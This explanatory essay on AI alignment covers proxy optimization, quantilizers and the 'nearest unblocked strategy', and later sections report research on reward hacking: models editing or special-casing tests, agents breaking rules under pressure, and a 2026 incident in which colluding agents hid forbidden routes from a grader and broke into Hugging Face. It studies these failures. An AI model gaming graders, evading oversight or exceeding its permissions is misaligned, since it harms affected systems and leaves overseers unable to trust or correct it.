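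Giving larger faces more credit would not make the AI favor faces of human size, however fast the credit grows with width. If credit grows with the area of the face, a thousand 10 cm faces earn 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 points, but a billion 1 mm faces earn 1,000,000,000 × 0.001² = 1,000. If a face of width d earns dᵏ points, the total is dᵏ⁻³, so the AI makes the faces as small as it can when k is below 3 and makes one enormous face when k is above 3. At exactly 3, every size ties. Someone would have to think of size and write in a preference for human-sized faces, and then do the same for whether a living person is behind the face.

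Even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines that Hibbard succeeds in teaching an AI exactly which facial expressions count as smiles. The AI seems to work while it is weak, because pleasing people is the only way it can get smiles. Once it has better technology, it wires a face into a permanent smile and makes copies. It fails because Hibbard wanted happiness, and smiles only tend to accompany happiness.

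### What happens to the variables an objective omits

Face size is an example of a general pattern. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that when an objective depends on only some of a problem's variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He adds that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

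The smallest version of this problem has two variables. Suppose a care home has 100 staff hours a day to divide between infection control (x) and keeping residents company (y). A program must maximize x, subject to x + y ≤ 100, and neither variable can be negative. Company doesn't itself lower the score, but moving any of its hours to infection control raises it, so the program chooses x = 100 and y = 0.

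Including company in the objective may not help. Suppose the program has 100 hours to allocate and maximizes 1.01x + y, where x is hours of infection control and y is hours of company. An even split scores 100.5 and all infection control scores 101, so the residents still get no company. When the objective and the budget are both linear, the best solution puts every hour into the activity that scores more per hour, even if the difference is slight.

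But if separate staff did the two jobs, the program would have no reason to change y. Russell's "often" therefore depends on whether the neglected variable uses something the objective needs. A narrow program competes with people for very little, but a powerful AI with an open-ended goal could use almost any material, energy or human attention, so it would compete with nearly everything else that needs them.

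Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They describe the world by a list of attributes, and a person's utility rises with each one. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, which forces trade-offs. The person gives a robot a proxy for this utility that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy as far as resources allow.

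Their first result is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. The proof repeats the care-home argument. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. They point out that the final state need not be bad, because the minimum might be tolerable.

Their main result is that optimizing an incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum. Compactness is also necessary, because without it the result would fail for some incomplete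 proxy.

The care home example shows how much depends on the floor. Suppose the true value of a day is either √x + √y or ln x + ln y. Both formulas have diminishing returns and favor an even split.

| Hours of company | Hours of infection control | Value by square roots | Value by logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 99 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
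| 0.01 | 99.99 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9999 | 10.0 | −4.6 |

With square roots, neglecting company entirely reduces value by less than a third from its best possible level. Value cannot fall below 10 on this path, which is too high to count as disaster. With logarithms, the loss has no limit, because no amount of infection control makes up for the disappearance of company. This second formula meets the theorem's conditions if each attribute is the logarithm of the hours. The theorem therefore does not settle how bad neglect is for any particular human value, which bears on whether slightly wrong values would ruin nearly everything.

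The table also shows that optimization can help before it harms. A home that starts with 90 hours of company gains from more infection control until the split is even. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two attributes at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero, so a company that stopped checking at 20 would miss the decline and think it had chosen a good metric.

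The theorem assumes that the proxy never changes and that optimization runs to completion, so it can't be used to predict when the harm will begin. It also covers only proxies that leave something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a related result for rewards that an AI learns from people's judgments. People often rate a situation highly because of what it leads to, as when they value savings because they want a holiday. A learner can mistake such a means for an end and hoard money that nobody spends. In the paper's example, even slightly confusing means with ends in the learned reward makes the policy that scores best on it do badly on the true reward. This constructed example doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that adding things to an objective can also go wrong.

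### What the argument assumes

Yudkowsky states two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that high intelligence has no necessary connection with benevolence. Here, it means that skill at searching does not by itself steer a system toward what people meant. That much is hard to deny, since the care-home program would give the same answer on a faster computer, and would maximize company instead if someone swapped the two letters in its objective.

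But the thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely training is to produce a capable system with a bad standard. Even if an AI that can learn a complicated goal can also reason about what that goal is, this would correct its early mistakes only if it were reasoning about what people want. If it were reasoning about how to get the most smiles, it would only get better at producing smiles.

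The second premise is that human values are complex. If they were simple, someone could write them down in full, and the plan with the highest score would be the one people wanted. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to find a utility function that captures it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how easily such a specification can fail, using an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump that makes a specified future come true. The machine has a regret button and treats any future in which the user presses it as extremely bad. The designer assumed that an unhappy user would live to press the button. Instead, a burning beam kills the user as she reaches for it, and the outcome scores well because the button was never pressed.

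Someone who believes that pleasure is the only good could reject this premise and accept Bostrom's electrodes as a success, provided the pleasure is real and lasts. Most people would not, so the premise looks right to them. But it is mainly an argument against writing values by hand. Image classifiers learn to recognize cats even though nobody has managed to define a cat in code, so a complicated concept can still be learned. The premise doesn't settle how reliable a learned standard is for the cases it scores highest.

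The argument also assumes that the AI searches widely, since a strange maximum does no harm if the AI never reaches it. Yudkowsky warns that the protection of a limited search can disappear when a system gains new abilities, and that its earlier good behavior is then weak evidence that it will stay safe. Several proposed fixes are meant to make the protection permanent by building an AI that does not maximize, or that has less to gain from maximizing.

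### Asking for less

Yudkowsky considers an AI version of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. The AI must fill a cauldron that holds four buckets of water. If its score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four. A rule against moving more than 50 kilograms of material also fails, because the AI builds other machines to carry the water. This is the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the option outside the rule that most resembles the forbidden one.

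A yes-or-no goal can still lead to a strange solution, even though extra water adds nothing to the score. Say the AI gets 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. An AI that is unsure of the outcome maximizes its expected score, which here equals the probability of success. Filling the cauldron once might succeed with probability 0.999. A fleet of machines that refill it repeatedly, in case one breaks or somebody removes some water, might raise that to 0.9999. The AI builds the fleet because it adds 0.0009 to the expected score and nothing in the goal counts against it.

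A penalty of 0.001 for building the fleet would reverse this decision. But it is hard to define a penalty that covers every way of gaining extra certainty. As the 50-kilogram rule shows, a penalty on the AI's own movements could miss the fleet. In a passage that IEET quotes, Bostrom adds that a sensible AI would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so after making a million paperclips it might keep going in case it had miscounted.

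Exact targets have a similar weakness. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* grants that Russell's warning is less obvious when the objective asks for a moderate amount of something, and considers an AI whose target is 15 widgets. If v is the number produced, the AI maximizes the expected value of −(v − 15)², which equals

−Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

The second term is zero for any plan that averages 15, but the first still rewards the AI for making production more predictable. Suppose an ordinary factory averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2, so it scores −4. If the AI takes control of its suppliers and keeps out anyone who might interrupt the work, it might cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and score −0.01. The average is still ordinary, but the variance is extremely small, and the AI may need a lot of power to keep it that low.

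These examples show that a modest goal can still reward extreme measures, but the size of the reward varies enormously. An AI that maximizes widgets gains without limit from conquering its suppliers, while the one with a target of 15 can never gain more than 4 points. Even a small penalty for disruption could outweigh those 4 points, if someone could define disruption properly.

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold, such as 0.999, instead of seeking the highest score. It has no reason to prefer the fleet to four buckets, or to reject it. Something else must decide between them, and Yudkowsky points out that this may be another optimizer. For example, the part of the system that suggests plans might favor whichever plan takes the least disk space to describe. A satisficer might also build a maximizer, since that is one way to pass the threshold. So its safety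 depends on which acceptable plan it chooses, which its definition doesn't specify.

### Sampling from ordinary actions

Quantilizers fill this gap by specifying how to choose. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced them in a paper summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A designer starts with a distribution over ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original weight. If q is 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of ordinary behavior.

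Keeping only 1% of actions makes each of them 100 times as likely as before. More generally, if a fraction q is kept, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behavior, as long as costs are never negative. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose one in a million ordinary actions floods the building, at a cost of $1 million, and the rest are harmless. Ordinary behavior then has an expected cost of $1. In the worst case, every flooding action falls in the top 1%, so the quantilizer chooses one with probability 1 in 10,000 and its expected cost is $100. A maximizer that ranks flooding first floods the building every time, at a cost of $1 million.

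Taylor also proves that no method can achieve a higher expected score than a quantilizer while guaranteeing that expected cost stays within this multiple, whatever the costs turn out to be.

Drawing 100 ordinary plans and keeping the best has the same upper limit, because a plan's chance of appearing among 100 draws is at most 100 times its chance of appearing in one. This is why the AI that compared a hundred plans of care chose sedation only about once in ten thousand decisions. The method also suggests a practical design. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model a natural way to build a quantilizer, and a language model trained to imitate human text is one possible source of ordinary actions.

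A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single response can become, while the KL penalty used in training penalizes only the average divergence. A model could make a response ten million times as likely and add only 0.16 nats of divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges much more, by ln 100 or about 4.6 nats, but it makes no response more than 100 times as likely. For rare disasters, the limit on each response matters more than the average divergence.

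The guarantee depends on the starting distribution, since it only limits expected harm to a multiple of the harm expected from ordinary behavior. If ordinary behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the guarantee might still allow a chance of one in 10,000, which may be far too high. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trustworthy distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. They also worry that people will be tempted to lower q, because doing so seems to improve performance even as the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure.

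Repetition weakens the guarantee further. At one chance in 10,000 per decision, a quantilizer that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one flood, compared with 1% for ordinary behavior. Harm that requires several steps is a greater problem. If a disaster takes three unusual actions and the quantilizer makes each 100 times as likely, the combination can become a million times as likely. Applying the method once to the whole sequence limits the increase to a factor of 100 again, but then the AI can't select the best action at each step, which makes it much less useful.

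A low-risk quantilizer may also fail at its task. If people almost never take the actions that would cure a disease, the best 1% of their actions will probably not cure it. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI is somewhat more hopeful, arguing that building a maximizer would be bizarre under a suitable distribution of actions, so the quantilizer would rarely do it. That argument weakens as it becomes common for people to build AI agents.

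### Protecting what the objective omits

Another approach keeps the maximizer and limits its side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain for the person. They recognize that this is difficult because the set of attributes is large and unknown. Holding attributes constant can also leave little room for improvement. For example, a care home that already uses all its hours could not add any infection control without taking time from something else.

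The paper also considers a person who keeps changing the proxy. At each step, the person tells the robot to improve whichever attributes currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the care home that starts with 90 hours of company, the person would ask for more infection control until the hours are even, then stop. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, things are guaranteed to keep improving for as long as some attributes matter more than others. If the robot might waste resources, the only instruction with no risk of loss is to switch off immediately.

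That approach works for a recommendation system whose managers review its effects every month, but it works much less well for an AI that can carry out a large plan between reviews or influence the reviewer.

### Whether a smarter system would know better

These precautions may seem unnecessary, since a very intelligent AI would surely know that people don't want a galaxy of tiny smiley faces. Hibbard made this objection in 2006, saying that the story depends on an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

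Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, develops the objection into a general argument. In the title scenario, an AI that must maximize human pleasure decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Its engineers protest that they never intended this and that its reasoning must contain an error. Loosemore argues that the AI can go ahead only if it treats its own conclusion as beyond question, an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility." He thinks no coherent intelligence could hold this doctrine, because an intelligent system would know that abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that cutting a long search short can change the answer.

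Bostrom, quoted by IEET, answers that the AI may fully understand what its programmers meant. But its goal is to make people happy as its code defines happiness, so it "will care about what we meant only instrumentally". It might study their intentions to seem cooperative until they can no longer stop it.

Whether Loosemore's argument works depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to bring about whatever the programmers meant by "happiness", their protest is strong evidence that the drip fails to achieve it, and an AI that ignored them would be making just the mistake he describes. But if the goal is to raise the output of a fixed pleasure detector, the protest is evidence about the programmers, not about whether the drip will raise the output. The AI can doubt all its beliefs, recheck its reasoning and still find that the drip scores highest. Similarly, people who use contraception know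 that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but this gives them no reason to want more children.

So Loosemore has not shown that an intelligent AI must adopt its programmers' intentions. But designers don't have to build the second kind of AI, and he proposes adding code that checks each plan with the programmers. In an earlier exchange that he quotes, Yudkowsky replied that an AI told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because an AI that must ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone.

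Hibbard is right if approval is a condition that every action must meet, but Yudkowsky is right if it is a quantity for the AI to increase. Hibbard's 2004 revision treated approval as a quantity to increase, since it used expressions of human agreement to reinforce the AI's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky predicts that an AI with this goal would mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes. Even if the AI must always ask before acting, the programmers approve only a description of its plan. An AI that compares millions of plans to find one they will approve may find one that sounds much better than it is.

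Loosemore also doubts that anyone will build the kind of AI these stories assume, with explicit statements of its goals and a formula for utility. He prefers systems in which a great many weak constraints settle on an answer together, and he cites the world's roughly seven billion people as existing examples. Today's language models look more like his alternative, since they are large networks whose individual parts mostly have no clear meaning. This weakens stories about an AI that consults a single written formula. But a single score can shape what a language model does, through a reward model in training or through best-of-n sampling.

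Loosemore's most optimistic claim is that even a badly designed logical AI would notice its own contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. This assumes the AI would settle the conflict in its programmers' favor, which is the point in dispute.

The order in which AI systems acquire goals and human concepts has changed since that debate. In the smiley-face story, the AI first gets its goal from a crude classifier and comes to understand people only later, when it no longer has a reason to adopt their view. Language models learn human concepts from text before developers train them to pursue anything, so developers can use those concepts as the standard, for instance by having a model judge whether people would call the outcome of a plan happy. Such a judge would reject the microscopic faces and the dopamine drip, but an optimizer searching for the plan it rates highest could find one that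 it overrates.

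## What happens when bad solutions are forbidden one by one

When a search finds a plan that people would hate, the obvious response is to forbid that plan and search again. Yudkowsky traces many rounds of this in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. In his example, an AI's goal is human happiness, measured by the state of people's brains. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After its programmers make it more capable, it begins to find options it had missed.

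| What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Giving people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| Inventing a happiness drug that is not on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Building a separate machine to give people heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
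| Paying humans to give people heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
| Advertising heroin so that people choose to take it | AIs persuading people to use drugs |
| Altering brains to make huge amounts of their own opiates | Nothing, because the AI no longer allows changes to its goal |

The programmers catch every plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI lets them edit its goal in every row but the last. Even with these advantages, they never anticipate its next bad plan. After the sixth penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well until it becomes capable enough to resist further edits and thinks of altering brains.

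Every round has the same structure. Let U be the AI's scoring rule and X the best option it can currently find. People dislike X, so they add a penalty P that covers X and whatever else they think belongs with it. The AI now maximizes U + P. But the penalty doesn't change what made X score well, so a similar option X′ that P doesn't quite cover can score almost as highly. If the AI can't find such an option yet, it chooses something harmless. The failure returns once it can find X′, and the next round starts with U + P as the scoring rule.

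Suppose chores earn 10 points of happiness and heroin earns 90. A penalty of 100 brings heroin down to −10, so the AI returns to chores. If it later thinks of cocaine, which earns 85, it will choose cocaine. Raising the heroin penalty to a million points would not have prevented this, because the AI was already avoiding heroin.

Rules that forbid nearly every harmful option can still fail completely. Suppose 1,000 harmful options score higher than doing chores, and each new rule forbids 90% of the ones earlier rules missed. After three rules, one harmful option remains. An AI that maximizes its score will choose that option every time once it can find it. Until then, it behaves just as it would if the rules covered everything.

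### When a ban is enough

Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions. The AI must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search in which whatever favored the forbidden solution could also favor a similar one. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the similar solutions with confidence. And people must lack an exact statement of what they value in that domain.

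Tic-tac-toe does not meet the richness condition because it has only nine squares, and a more capable program cannot find others. The center lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three, and the middle of an edge on two. Someone who forbids a program from playing in the center can check the other eight squares and see that none lies on as many lines.

Chess is far too rich to check in this way, but it doesn't meet the condition about value, because its rules define checkmate exactly. If you forbid a strong program from making one winning move, it looks for another, as you would want. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a clumsy early program that, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

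Looking for a substitute when a solution is forbidden can be reasonable. A delivery driver who finds a road closed and takes the next one is also following the nearest unblocked strategy. The search does harm when the standard used to choose the substitute is wrong, because banning one bad solution doesn't correct that standard.

### One word for a complicated region

An AI that keeps returning with another drug can seem perverse, because a person told "make people happy, but not in some weird, worthless way" would understand after one or two examples. Yudkowsky explains the difference with the word "poisonous". To us it is one simple idea that places foods on the single scale we care about, from safe to deadly. But the set of poisonous molecules has no simple chemical description. Two molecules can look alike although only one is poisonous, and very different molecules can kill in different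 ways.

The word "worthless" summarizes even more information. If an AI had the full human concept, a single instruction to avoid worthless kinds of happiness would rule out heroin, the advertising campaign and the altered brains. If the AI lacks the concept, programmers must convey it through rules and examples, and Yudkowsky doubts that any set of examples they wrote would cover every way an outcome can be worthless.

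He concludes that an AI should work from a list of permitted kinds of action rather than a list of forbidden ones. A list of forbidden actions allows any option nobody has thought about, so it lets more through as the AI grows more capable, while a list of permitted actions excludes such options and stays as strict as it was.

A list of permitted actions also excludes good ideas nobody has had yet. An AI restricted to approved treatments could not try a new cure until someone approved it. An AI that maximizes within a permitted category can also still end up at a strange extreme, as edge instantiation predicts. For example, "giving approved medicines" includes giving far too much of them.

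One step of this argument is weaker for today's language models. They have already learned words like "worthless", so an instruction that uses such a word can convey much more than a programmer's list of examples. Experiments on cheating models partly show how well such instructions work.

### Would anyone build such a system?

In the comments on the article, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agreed with most of the reasoning but drew a different lesson. He called a system that maximizes X with an improvised penalty for bad solutions "totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. He argued that if people can't define what they want, they have to build something that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. He expected reasonable researchers to work on designs that would either work or fail for subtle reasons. He added that when such researchers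 say the problem isn't serious, they may only mean that they don't expect advanced AI to pursue an explicitly written goal.

Yudkowsky was unsure exactly where he and Christiano disagreed. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will choose actions by their consequences, or otherwise maximize something over a rich set of options. Yudkowsky thought they would. He expected Christiano to reply that approval-directed agents, which do whatever an overseer would approve of most highly, don't work this way. Yudkowsky suspected that they would turn out to, once someone worked out the design in more detail.

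Both have a point. Developers don't train leading models by writing a formula for happiness and adding a penalty for heroin. But when a model finds a way to cheat the grader that scores it in training, they often fix that flaw and continue, so they are still correcting the scoring one flaw at a time.

### Substitutes for banned drugs

Lawmakers have long banned bad practices one by one. Yudkowsky notes that when a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that is technically legal. Drug bans are a useful comparison because each substitute is a specific chemical that officials can name and count.

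In April 2010 the United Kingdom banned mephedrone, a stimulant that sellers had been marketing openly. Officials expected substitutes, so the ban covered a family of related chemicals defined by their structure. A close relative called naphyrone fell outside the definition. Sellers promoted it as a legal replacement, and the government banned it in July.

The European Union's drugs agency recorded 24 new psychoactive substances in 2009 and 101 in 2014. Online sales were growing and laboratories were looking harder for new drugs, so bans can't explain all the increase. Still, the steady supply of unlisted chemicals made it hard to keep any list of banned drugs up to date.

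Some governments stopped relying on lists. The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 prohibits the supply of substances that affect the mind, whatever their chemistry, with exemptions for things such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. The Act resembles Yudkowsky's list of permitted actions, because it already covers drugs that haven't been invented yet. A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling the banned substances, but that street dealers had taken over supply.

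Banning a whole category can still leave substitutes outside it. In 2019 China controlled all fentanyl-type opioids as a class. Nitazenes, opioids with a different chemical structure, then became more common and made up six of the seven new opioids that the EU drugs agency recorded in 2023. But the agency recorded only 26 new substances of all kinds that year, so broader laws may have slowed the search for substitutes.

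Once a law leaves no loopholes, a seller can only stop selling or break the law. The 2016 Act seems to have produced both responses, as many shops stopped selling and dealers carried on illegally.

### Models told not to cheat

When a rule blocks an AI agent's goal, the agent can similarly give up, break the rule, or pursue the goal in a way the rule doesn't cover. Only the last is a nearest unblocked strategy, although reports of misbehaving models often group it with rule-breaking.

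Some of the best-known cases are plain rule-breaking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that scored its work. On one task, METR tested several added instructions, running each 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and most runs still included a plan to cheat. Even when told that the task would help scientists and had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. On another task, METR asked o3 whether its plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 often cheated after being told not to. In these runs, o3 understood the instruction and ignored it, so it had no need to search for a loophole.

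*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) comes closer to observing a search. It takes programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. In one task, the function should return 2 according to the description, but the altered test requires 3. A program that follows the description cannot pass, so every pass involves cheating. The instructions always ban modifying the tests.

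Some models modified the tests anyway. Others left them alone and cheated in ways the ban did not cover. They wrote programs that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass, that answered differently depending on how often the test had called them, or that changed the meaning of "equals" so any comparison succeeded. In one set of realistic tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of these four methods in more than 14% of their cheats. Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder modified the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

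The methods the ban didn't mention look like nearest unblocked strategies, but every prompt contained the ban, so nobody knows how often the models would have used those methods without it. Writing a program that recognizes one test may be the easiest way to cheat even without the ban.

Another of their experiments enforced the ban by making the tests read-only. This worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. It would have made little difference if Opus had always switched to another method, so blocking its most common method seems to have stopped much of its cheating, which suggests it wasn't searching persistently for alternatives. However, Zhong and colleagues undid edits to the tests when they scored the code, so a model may not always have had any sign that it needed another method. Read-only tests also left other ways of cheating available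 to models that used them.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more on one set of simpler tasks. With little guidance beyond the ban, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape their code around the test. Under that prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. On the realistic tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under strict instructions. Letting the models hand the problem to a human reduced GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Opus 4.1.

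The option of handing over the problem gives an agent a permitted action when honest work cannot succeed, rather than adding another prohibition. This may be why it helped where further warnings had not. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a similarly large effect from one sentence that clarified the agent's priorities. In 279 of 280 episodes with that sentence, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. A short statement of what people want can therefore exclude many cheats that nobody has listed, at least when the model already understands the conflict. This is a better result than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest.

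Detailed prohibitions help as well. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings that each offered a way to score well by misbehaving. When told not to use that specific exploit, every model cheated less except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated to begin with. Cheating dropped nearly to zero in a setting where a sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid sales, but only slightly in the programming settings, perhaps because code offers more ways around a rule. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in real use, because developers won't know every exploit they need to prohibit.

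They also compared low and high reasoning effort. Every model they tested this way cheated more on average with high effort, though the difference was within the margin of error for half of them. One would expect a weak effect like this if extra thinking sometimes turns up options that a model would otherwise have missed.

Agents can also look for a permitted solution, find none, and then break the rule. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes an agent that must get someone to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using air travel. It looks up trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, tries several alternatives, and finally treats the ban on flying as negotiable. The agent was searching for a way to comply, which is almost the reverse of looking for a loophole. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that when urgency was not emphasized, an agent at the same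 dead end refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

An agent can exploit a loophole and plainly violate a rule at the same time. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests agents on realistic office work. In 99.1% of the 1,016 violations where the agent persisted with its task, the relevant rule had appeared on its screen. The researchers had a judge examine 178 runs, and the most common path, taken in 52 of them, was to use a procedure for exceptions after the normal one was blocked. One agent did this after noting that the procedure was for re-sending payments a bank had returned. This is a nearest unblocked strategy, since the agent found a neighboring route to the same result when the normal procedure was blocked, and it also violates the written rule.

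Training could make loopholes more common than instructions do. Suppose a developer uses a second model to detect cheating and lowers the first model's reward whenever it is caught. The penalty applies only to detected cheating, and the closest alternative is cheating that the detector misses. METR warns against this approach, citing OpenAI's finding that training a model not to exploit a task can lead it to cheat in subtler ways. METR prefers to fix the flaw in the scoring code rather than penalize the model for exploiting it. That avoids rewarding concealment, but the developer still has to find the flaws one at a time.

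### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden code from a piece of software by exploiting one specified weakness, and its instructions ruled out any other approach. Many of the exercises could not be solved that way.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had soon learned to work out the hidden codes without solving the exercises, but they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained by a forbidden route. They spent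 much of their effort making a forbidden route look like the permitted one, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how the grader worked.

Among the AI cases, this is the clearest example of searching for a way around a rule. The agents expected the grader to penalize any violations it detected, so they looked for ones it would miss. The search was pointless because OpenAI's actual grader checked only the code.

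Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the agents kept to a boundary against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) but took other actions that "went against the spirit of the values they were taught". He uses this to illustrate a weakness of a common training method, in which a grader rewards a model for following written principles while it learns to complete tasks. He says the method works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers and how well the model generalizes from them.

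The evidence for the boundary is a small episode in which one agent thought of emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, wondered whether that would be social engineering, and asked the other agents for consent. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first dropped the idea. Both kept taking part in a far more serious intrusion.

Pachocki reads this as a rule that generalized narrowly. The rule against manipulating people did not extend to breaking into computers, which its authors would have considered at least as bad. The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to deceive the grader, not out of the ban on manipulation, and it would probably have happened even if nobody had thought of sending an email.

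However, a single vetoed email is weak evidence that hundreds of agents shared a boundary. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that had several stolen credentials and chose the one whose account looked most likely to get a request approved. That comes close to manipulating whoever approves requests. It suggests that agents followed even the rule against social engineering most reliably in the most recognizable case, sending a message to a real person.

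Many of the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. The agents understood more of what people wanted than they were willing to act on, so giving them a more accurate concept of "out of scope" would not have been enough.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, to stay within their permissions during long tasks, and to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. The first two address behavior seen in this incident, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different. Training models to stop safely could prevent a wider range of failures, because it doesn't require anyone to guess what an agent might try next. It would also have applied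 to most of the agents involved. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages.

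## Whether people's own concepts have answers at the extremes

An AI can share the human concept of happiness in a strange new case only if that concept has an answer there. Scott Alexander doubts that it always does. His essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* starts with happiness surveys, where which countries rank highest depends on the question. Scandinavian countries lead when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. Australia does well when countries are ranked by how few people have depression.

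Alexander was summarizing an article, probably Scientific American's *Finland Is the Happiest Country in the World*, in which a Finnish well-being researcher makes much the same comparison, though without Australia. The researcher names Togo and Senegal as leaders on meaning, cites one comparison that ranks Finland second among Western countries for depression, and concludes that happiness as such may not exist.

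Alexander thinks that goes too far. Everyone agrees that a millionaire who spends his days hiking and playing with his children is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, so the word must refer to something. He compares the word to "strong". Grip strength and arm strength are so closely correlated that we can call Mike Tyson stronger than an 80-year-old woman without saying which we mean. But if Tyson has the stronger arm and another champion the stronger grip, it is unclear who is stronger.

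### The rankings today

Current surveys mostly support him. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries by how people rate their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?* gives the share of people in 2024 who felt enjoyment during a lot of the previous day. The table compares Finland with the five countries that lead on enjoyment.

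| Country | Average life rating | Rank on life rating | Felt enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 7.76 | 1 | not in the top five |
| Denmark | 7.54 | 3 | 93% |
| Mexico | 6.97 | 12 | 90% |
| Guatemala | 6.53 | 42 | 88% |
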